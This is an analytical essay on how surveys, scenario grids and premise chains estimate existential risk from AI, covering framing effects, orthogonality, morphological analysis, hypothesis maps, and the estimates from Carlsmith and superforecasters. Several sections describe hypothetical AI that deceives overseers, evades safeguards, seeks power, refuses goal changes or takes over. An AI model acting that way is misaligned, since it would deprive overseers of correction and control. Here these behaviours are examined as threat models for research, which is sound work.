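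The tasks question also told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. This difference could explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to expect an enormous disruption for it to explain all 69 years. An experiment could separate these explanations, for instance by putting the warm-up before the tasks question.

A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks at 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34 years. Grace and colleagues combine both sets of answers with equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

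The widely reported forecast of 2047 therefore comes from one of several wordings. Adamczewski found that it had received far more attention than the forecast of 2116, and calculated that combining the tasks and occupations answers gives 2073. Even that date can mislead, because many respondents put the chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2100 close to 0% and many others put it close to 100%, so few were near the average.

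### How wording affects estimates of extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", again in more than one way:

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
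| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Yet respondents gave higher probabilities on average to the question about losing control. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would be unusual by chance, and the 2022 survey had a difference in the same direction. Naming a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, so this is a framing effect and doesn't show that any individual's probabilities were incoherent.

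Another comparison comes closer to showing inconsistency within individuals, because respondents answered both one of these three questions and a further one. The further question told them to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. Yet the average for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances was 16.2%, without any assumption that such machines will exist.

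Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so each person's probability for extremely bad outcomes should normally be at least as high as their probability for extinction. If everyone had followed that rule, the averages would have too. The averages did not, so some respondents seem to have given inconsistent probabilities.

The answers may be consistent if respondents see permanent disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad, or expect AI to cause a catastrophe before it can do every task. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists uncertainty about which outcomes respondents had in mind as one of the surveys' main weaknesses. The format may also have affected the answers, since a person who must divide 100% among several outcomes has less to give to each.

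Some sets of answers are consistent. The median respondent in 2023 gave roughly even odds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. On a separate question, the median chance of a dramatic acceleration was 20% within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80% within thirty years. Roughly even odds within five years fits between those two estimates.

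Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger framing effect outside the AI Impacts surveys. They gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those from graduates who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers are equally sensitive to framing, we can learn very little from a median estimate of 5%.

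AI Impacts replies that nobody has replicated this result, and that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, although they had presumably seen other examples of unlikely events.

The reply makes it hard to believe that most respondents meant a tiny number, but it doesn't show that they had a settled number in mind. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought. AI Impacts reasonably treats this as evidence that worried researchers aren't driving the result. However, 5% may also be what people tend to write when something seems unlikely but not absurd.

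### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The review from early 2026 treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a panel that tracks changing forecasts, so it is a better guide to current expectations.

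Other groups have since asked AI researchers different questions. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people contacted for that survey replied. But the UCL and AI Impacts results may not conflict, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still care more about other problems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

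In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% had chosen faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but asking whether to slow AI down is different from asking which speed would make someone most optimistic. The AI Impacts results show that even smaller differences between questions can change the answers considerably.

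### When the group is inconsistent but its members are not

Suppose three experts agree that AI will cause a catastrophe if, and only if, it has harmful goals and people are unable to correct it. They vote as follows:

| | Harmful goals? | Unable to correct it? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

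Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that it isn't limited to majority voting. No rule for combining judgments can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of votes, treats all voters equally, and decides each statement only from the votes on it, using the same method for every statement.

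A group can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. In this example, the first procedure leads to a prediction of catastrophe and the second doesn't. Someone summarising a survey can therefore make the experts look alarmed or relaxed by choosing between the procedures, even if they report every vote accurately.

Actual survey results allow for this. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge, and 65% did not agree that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. The share holding both views could be anywhere from 16% to 51%, so these totals don't establish that most experts expect AI to resist control and doubt that people could stop it. A count of complete configurations would give the exact share.

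Probabilities have the same problem. Here three experts estimate the chance of harmful goals and the chance that people will be unable to correct an AI that has them:

| | Harmful goals | Unable to correct it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The median estimate of the overall risk is 0.09. Multiplying the two component medians gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times as much, so a researcher who compared these figures might wrongly conclude that the individual experts' answers were inconsistent.

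Using means doesn't solve it. The mean of the experts' overall estimates is 0.143, but the product of the mean answers is again 0.25. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether high answers to one question go with high or low answers to the other:

mean of products = product of means + covariance

Here the covariance is negative (−0.107) because the expert most worried about goals is the least worried about correction. If each expert were equally worried about both, with answers of (0.9, 0.9), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the mean overall estimate would be 0.357, compared with 0.25 from multiplying the average answers. Field's correlations suggest that this second pattern may be closer to how people think about AI. If so, multiplying average answers would make experts seem less worried than they are.

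Anyone who puts Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities to a group should therefore calculate each person's total first and only then take the median.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning between premises. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) make this objection to the standard argument for existential risk. The argument's first premise, as they present it, is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent system's only goal might be to make paper clips.

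Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about losing control requires *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the two premises use different notions of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false if they use the same notion. A system with general intelligence might reflect on paper clips and decide that they don't matter much, while a system with only instrumental intelligence might never outwit humanity in every domain. They accept that instrumentally intelligent AI could still cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

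The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defended the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The natural defence is to use the instrumental notion of intelligence throughout. A system that is better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and research could take control without any wisdom about what to want. It could also understand moral arguments well enough to predict how people will respond to them. But if its goal is to make paper clips, and it judges a proposed change of goal by that goal, it will refuse because the change would lead to fewer paper clips.

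This defence assumes that a system can understand a reason to change its goals without being motivated by it. Some philosophers deny that this is possible for a fully rational agent, so they can still accept Müller and Cannon's objection. For them, the disagreement is about how reasons motivate, a much older dispute in moral philosophy that a survey of AI researchers is unlikely to settle.

Proponents can also defend the argument without claiming that every level of intelligence is compatible with every goal. They need to show only a serious chance that people will build a very capable system with some harmful goal. Stuart Russell's version of the worry, which doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, is that a very capable AI will follow people's instructions literally and miss what they really wanted. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem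 or one of the most important in the field.

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but it doesn't defeat every version of the argument. Survey designers can avoid most of the ambiguity by describing abilities instead of asking about "intelligence", as AI Impacts did with its questions about tasks. They would then need a separate component question, which neither AI Impacts nor Field included, about whether a system with all those abilities would give up a harmful goal after thinking it over.

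## Combinations of views that have gone unexamined

Even a short list of component questions allows far more combinations of answers than people have ever published, so most combinations appear to have no supporters. There are three possible reasons for this. A combination may be *impossible* because some of its answers contradict each other. It may be possible but *unheld*, meaning that nobody believes it. Or it may be *overlooked*, meaning that some people believe it but public debate covers only two camps, one that expects a superintelligent AI to take over and one that thinks this fear is hype.

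Researchers need different evidence to call a combination of views impossible, unheld or overlooked. They can judge whether it is impossible from the meaning of the answers alone, as in the pair checks of morphological analysis. A survey can't settle that, since people sometimes hold contradictory views. To call a combination unheld, researchers need each respondent's answers to all the questions, because totals like those from Field's survey don't show how many people hold a given combination. To call it overlooked, they also need to search what people have already written.

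Small samples can miss combinations of views even when the answers are complete. If none of 79 randomly chosen experts holds a particular combination, up to 3.7% of all experts could still hold it, at 95% confidence. In a field of 3,000 researchers, that would be about 110 people.

### Fifteen million futures

Kilian and colleagues used morphological analysis on AI in 2022, partly to find relationships that nobody had examined. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible answers, which they called conditions. Six dimensions concern the technology, such as how capable it becomes and how quickly it changes. Three concern competition and the types of risk, and five concern who builds AI and how people control it. Ten dimensions have three conditions and four have four, so the number of configurations is

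3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544

They give the number of conditions as 47, although the dimensions in this calculation have only 46.

They then surveyed people from universities, AI companies, online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. Respondents rated each condition separately for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. There were 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

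| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Several leading companies have advanced AI | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| A single laboratory or government programme has it | 0.38 | 0.75 |

These opinions date from 2022, when the image generator DALL-E 2 was a recent milestone, and they are of no use as forecasts today. Even then they weren't really probabilities, because the likelihoods for the three periods add up to 1.51, although advanced AI can arrive in only one of them.

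Kilian and colleagues then ran the consistency check. Their only example of what it removed is "duplicative self-referenced parameters", which seems to mean pairing a condition with itself or with another answer to the same question. They report that 1,120 pairs remained, which is puzzling because 47 conditions form only 1,081 distinct pairs. Their appendix lists 49 conditions under 15 headings, and pairing each condition with all those under other headings gives 1,119. If that is roughly how they reached their figure, the check removed hardly any pairs of answers to different questions.

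A real consistency check can rule out many combinations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which uses the same method to imagine distant futures for human technology, rated 20 pairs for consistency from 0 to 3 and eliminated the eight that scored below 2.

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging the scores of its two conditions. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. This can't be the probability of both happening, which is at most 0.51. The average also doesn't reflect whether the conditions are compatible. A fast takeoff would get nearly the same score paired with "under 20 years" as with "over 40 years".

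They also built a network linking conditions whose scores were correlated, and it split into two communities. One included fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and arrival in under 20 years, while the other included cooperation, strong governance and arrival in over 40 years. Like Field's "tool" and "agent" clusters, these communities group answers rather than people, so they aren't evidence that people fall into two camps.

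Kilian and colleagues found correlations as high as 0.99 between whole dimensions, for instance between race dynamics and the type of developer. They first averaged each person's scores for all the conditions in a dimension. But averaging someone's scores for weak, moderate and strong governance hides which of the three that person expects. The average mostly reflects how high the person's scores tend to be, which could make almost any two dimensions look related.

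Finally, an algorithm sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores, and the researchers turned the groups into four scenarios:

| Scenario | How AI develops | Arrival | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, as countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Through competition between very powerful companies | About 2042 to 2062 | Institutions that can't keep up |
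| Shadow Intelligent Networks | As a network of many limited systems | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals in runaway networks |
| Emergence | In a sudden leap during an arms race | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

Two pairs can have similar scores and still be unrelated, so this sorting doesn't show that the parts of a scenario belong together. In Accelerating Change, safety standards and governance improve despite international rivalry, a combination that Kilian and colleagues note is rare in similar scenarios. This is the closest they come to finding an unexamined configuration, but they don't explain what would cause governance to improve in such a world. Shadow Intelligent Networks is closely modelled on a framework Eric Drexler published in 2019.

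The study therefore maps possible futures, not people's views. The researchers could have mapped views from the same survey by taking the condition each respondent rated likeliest in each dimension. That would have given up to 79 complete configurations, and we could see how many fell outside the two communities. But they would have filled at most 0.0005% of the space, so we could have learned little from any particular configuration being empty.

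### A smaller grid

With a smaller grid, it is possible to look at the gaps individually. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The description has seven dimensions:

- *Intent:* whether anyone means to cause the harm.
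- *Competency:* whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- *Entity:* whether the harm comes from people, AI or both.
- *Polarity:* whether one agent causes it or several interacting agents do.
- *Linearity:* whether it follows a direct path or spreads through feedback and cascades.
- *Reach:* whether it stays among those involved or affects outsiders.
- *Order:* whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

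Entity has three possible values and the others have two, which makes 192 combinations. Chin marks some entries as "variable". If those entries can take any value, the six risks in the summary table cover 31 combinations and leave 161 uncovered. The fuller description of gradual loss of control leaves two more entries open, which would raise the number covered to 40.

Chin chose three of the six risks because AI companies already test for them, and the other three because people increasingly take them seriously and they have distinct combinations of attributes. None of the six is both intentional and non-linear, so all 48 combinations with those two values are empty. Chin didn't set out to search these gaps, but they suggest a danger that the list leaves out, in which someone deliberately sets off a cascade of failures.

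Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described a danger of this kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where an orchestrated cyberattack on power grids across three continents leads to economic crashes, unrest and war. The combination was empty only because none of the six risks Chin chose fits it. Chin also classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as confined to those involved, although an engineered pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with it. Changing that one classification would fill one of the 161 gaps.

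### Three positions outside the two camps

Several positions on AI fit neither camp. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades, because new methods have to be turned into products that people and organisations then have to learn to use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs, and that governments should prepare for unforeseen harms rather than try to prevent superintelligence.

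In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people as a whole could lose the ability to influence what happens to them even if every AI system follows its instructions and none tries to take control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to change the laws that might otherwise protect people from them.

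Kasirzadeh describes another kind of risk, accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and end in collapse. In her example, set in 2040, an attack on the power grids comes after manipulation and surveillance have become widespread, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people have stopped trusting what they read.

Here are the three positions as short configurations, next to the sudden takeover that they reject or set aside:

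| | Sudden takeover | Normal technology | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a leap in capability | Starts the catastrophe | Small until people adopt the technology | No leap needed | No leap needed |
| Source of danger | One misaligned superintelligence | Accidents, misuse and social harms | Institutions that no longer need people | Many harms that reinforce each other |
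| Human control | Lost once the AI acts | Achievable with existing kinds of safeguards | Lost by default, even if AI is obedient | Weakens along with institutions |
| Outcome | Extinction or collapse | Large but gradual change | Permanent loss of influence | Irreversible collapse after a shock |

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, groups gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk together as "gradual scenarios". They have a lot in common, but someone watching for one could easily miss the other, because accumulative risk involves visible crises, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen during an economic boom in which people are richer than ever.

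Jedlička's main objection is that both positions describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people who feared losing their jobs or influence would organise, and AI policy might change abruptly as a result. It is fair to criticise the two papers for giving so little space to successful resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička proposes another combination, in which technology advances gradually but the expectation of superintelligence causes sudden social upheaval before any such system exists.

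Narayanan and Kapoor argued from the history of technology, Kulveit and colleagues from institutional incentives, Kasirzadeh from the study of complex systems, and Jedlička from sociology. None of them reached their position by working systematically through a grid of possible views.

They weren't entirely new either. Kulveit and colleagues trace their idea back to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that evolutionary development might slowly erode humanity's core values. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI pursues whatever is easy to measure. The closest anyone came to finding such an idea by classifying risks was a taxonomy that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published in 2023, four years after Christiano's essay. One of its categories is a gradual handover of control driven by competition between institutions. Kilian and colleagues' list of conditions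 also includes a decline in human values as AI takes over decisions, but only as part of one of many answers.

People already held at least two of these positions, but they had been overlooked. In 2024 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at 50%, in addition to other risks from AI. This shows that some researchers believe something close to the combination of obedient AI and high risk, which a careless consistency check would exclude. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already shared their view, but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. That report is based on conversations, not a survey, so we don't know how common the view was.

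Kasirzadeh makes a similar case about people who worry about the social harms of AI. Geoffrey Hinton has said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru differ from his and aren't "existentially serious". But someone can worry about surveillance and manipulation because they might eventually lead to an existential catastrophe. A survey that asked people to choose between present harms and existential risk would miss this view.

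A grid can also miss people who reject its questions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they decline to give probabilities. They would have trouble answering a question about how soon AI will move far beyond human level, and counting them as "not this century" would misstate their reasons. Each question therefore needs an option for people who think it makes no sense.

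### When is an empty configuration a discovery?

A combination may have gone unexamined only because nobody has a reason to hold it. Beliefs about AI tend to come in bundles because one belief about causes can settle many questions at once. Someone who thinks clever enough software can overcome any obstacle will probably expect fast progress, rapid adoption and a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that combining their view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI soon becomes superintelligent, may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

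The organisation behind *AI 2027* has listed where it disagrees with them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes six of their claims:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- Strict limits apply to the speed of AI progress.
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
- Control is enough to reduce the risk, even without alignment.
- Society can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
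- It shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

If people can accept or reject each of the six claims, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor present the two as accepting all six, and reject all six themselves, which leaves 62 others.

Few of those 62 are contradictory. For example, AI could spread slowly and still be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a person can therefore coherently accept one set and not the other. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, takes another mixed position. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right precisely because AI is *not* normal, since the West then needs to keep up its defences. The warning about a hodgepodge applies only to people in the middle who borrow conclusions from both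 sides without any account of how they fit together.

Other methods of building scenarios therefore require more than compatible answers. *Polyscene* (2026) describes one called cross-impact balance analysis, in which analysts judge how strongly each answer promotes or hinders the others, and keep only combinations whose answers support one another. Rapid adoption and strict regulation may be compatible, for example, but the analysts would ask whether either makes the other more likely. A combination that passes this test can still fail to make sense as a story, according to *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026).

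An empty configuration becomes interesting only when someone can explain how its answers could all come about together. Nobody can look for such explanations for 15 million configurations, so it is more practical to start from a position that somebody has already argued for and change one answer at a time. In a grid like Kilian and colleagues', with 46 answers to 14 questions, only 32 positions differ from any given one by a single answer.

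A good combination to examine is gradual disempowerment with a fast takeoff and successful alignment. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI improves in small steps, but their argument requires only that AI becomes better than people at the work institutions need. If AI improved in a sudden leap and the resulting systems were obedient, governments and companies would still have less reason to care about people, and there would be less time to protect human influence by law. People who expect a fast takeoff and think that alignment will succeed would therefore still have a danger to plan for. The example of the deliberate cascade shows that the literature would have to be searched before calling this idea new.

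## Maps of hypotheses and chains of premises

A grid of component questions shows which answers are compatible, but not why anyone would accept them. Suppose someone believes that advanced AI will have goals of its own and that it will improve very quickly. A consistency check would find no conflict between these beliefs, but it wouldn't record whether either is a reason for the other, or whether the two together are a reason to expect a catastrophe.

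A *hypothesis map* is a diagram with a box for each disputed claim and an arrow between two boxes wherever accepting one claim should make the other seem more or less likely. Someone who rejects the conclusion can trace the arrows backwards until they reach a claim they disagree with. A *chain of premises* is a single path through such a map, with a probability for each step. It leaves out much of the argument but is far easier to put numbers on, so chains have produced more evidence about where people disagree.

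### A map of the alignment debate

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the claims that divided researchers working on *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseer intends. It lists 15 hypotheses, each worded as a question, and uses arrows to connect them to one another, to ways AI could go wrong and to lines of research that might help.

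One branch starts with whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. AGI here means AI that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant mental work. People might build such agents on purpose, because they are more efficient or easier to think about. An agent might also emerge by accident through *mesa-optimisation*, in which a process optimising for one thing produces a system that optimises for another. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans also pursue pleasure when it doesn't lead to more children.

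If AGI is an agent, the next question is whether people would see a catastrophic failure coming. An agent could have reasons to deceive its overseers, and it might find a way round any safeguard that falls short of a near-proof. If people wouldn't see the failure coming, the branch leads to a superintelligence that pursues its own goals and nobody can correct. If AGI is instead a collection of specialised services, people have more chances to fix mistakes as they go. Cottier and Shah include a separate hypothesis that small problems could still add up to a catastrophe.

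The branch helps explain a dispute about research methods. Some researchers want something close to a mathematical guarantee before anyone builds AGI, while others would rather experiment and correct errors along the way. Cottier and Shah think the question about agents is a strong crux for this dispute, but they based this on their reading of the debate and didn't test it on the people involved.

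An arrow on the map means only that one claim is evidence about another, and Cottier and Shah tell readers not to follow arrows blindly. The reasons for some arrows have also been lost. A reader who asked why one arrow was there was told that a few months had passed and nobody had written down the reason in detail. Ritchey's rule of recording the reason for every judgement that isn't obvious would have prevented this.

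The map also leaves out claims that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis. Two years later Müller and Cannon published their objection to the standard argument for AI risk, and that objection centers on the thesis. A map of disagreements within one community can therefore miss the claims that outsiders reject.

David Manheim, Daniel Eth, Aryeh Englander and others then extended the diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) describes a plan to map the debate and then turn the map into software that calculates probabilities. The larger map starts with progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI research, and has a longer branch about agents than the original. In that branch, an AI agent may try to improve itself or design a successor. If that is feasible, progress could accelerate suddenly, and one system or group of systems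 could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and cause an existential catastrophe. Another branch ends in a gradual loss of control without a takeover.

The team published the qualitative map in a series of eight posts. The team also intended to collect probabilities from experts and use them to calculate how likely each outcome was, but in 2021 that part was still mostly a plan. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a first version of the software, which can accept such estimates, but does not give an estimate of the risk.

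The numbers lagged behind because a single box can require so many of them. If five yes-or-no claims point to a box, an expert has to give 2⁵ = 32 probabilities for it, one for each combination of answers. *AMTAIR*, a funding proposal from around 2025, would automate some of this work for about $200,000 by having language models extract claims and arrows from published papers. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 identified the main variables and causal links in a well-known report on AI risk about as accurately as people did by hand. That would make maps much easier to draw and update. But most papers don't state a probability for each combination of claims, so experts would still have to supply many of the numbers.

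### Six premises about power-seeking AI

That report was by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and it needs only six numbers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and they understand what they could do with power over people. The argument is that by 2070:

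1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
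6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He warned that the total was unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave anything from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

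Twelve reviewers of the report also gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Here are six of them, with their percentages for each premise:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65% |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30% |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2% |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2% |
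| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, but they nearly agree about whether people will be able to build such systems by 2070 and give the same answer about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. They disagree most about whether safe systems will be much harder to build and whether failures could grow until humanity lost control.

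Wallace and the anonymous reviewer reach the same overall estimate but agree on very little. Wallace thinks these systems probably won't exist by 2070 but would almost certainly cause enormous damage if the first three premises were true. The anonymous reviewer is fairly sure they will exist and thinks people would probably prevent such damage. Evidence that the systems were close to being built would therefore alarm Wallace much more than the reviewer.

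In the table, Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the overall estimate didn't have to come from the six premises and could include catastrophes that happen in some other way. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for Carlsmith's argument and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Kokotajlo also worried that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives answers that are too low.

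### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the six premises to superforecasters. They answered alone at first, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' answer relative to Carlsmith's |
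|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times higher |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 58% | 1.5 times higher |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 times lower |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 times lower |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 times lower |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 25 times lower |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. If they had given his answers to the last three premises, their overall estimate would have been 10%, twice his.

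Persuading them that AI will arrive soon or be hard to align would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement. The largest difference is over whether AI systems that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, and so over how well people can correct failures.

The disagreement over the last premise is different because whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends largely on what one values, as Carlsmith points out. A good forecasting record is therefore little help. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate for this premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

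When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, not 0.2%, but medians can differ like this even if every forecaster is consistent. They also gave an 80% chance of the systems in Carlsmith's first premise by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then, which seems odd. The definitions differ, since Carlsmith's systems need to excel only at some tasks, but he doubts that this justifies such a large gap.

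### Counting ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the risk from four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a catastrophe happens only if the holes line up and all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each succeeds, assuming the earlier ones have failed, then

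p(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

With a 50% chance for each, the risk is 6.25%. With 10% for each, it is 66%, and with 90%, it is 0.01%. Someone who is most hopeful about alignment might give 10% to scientific barriers, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, which makes the risk 21.6%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that optimists should have to defend at least one story about how humanity might survive AI, since these stories sound speculative too, like the stories about how AI might destroy humanity. They also argue that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. But under the formula, a 68% chance for each of the four stories is enough to bring the risk down to 1%, and 82% brings it down to 0.1%. It would be harder to justify 68% for oversight after everything else had failed, but 68% is not an extreme number.

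The list may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that there could be many superhuman AI systems, with the aligned ones keeping the others in check. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth way to survive. A 50% chance of it would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk estimate. They also agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, since any way to survive they missed would reduce it.

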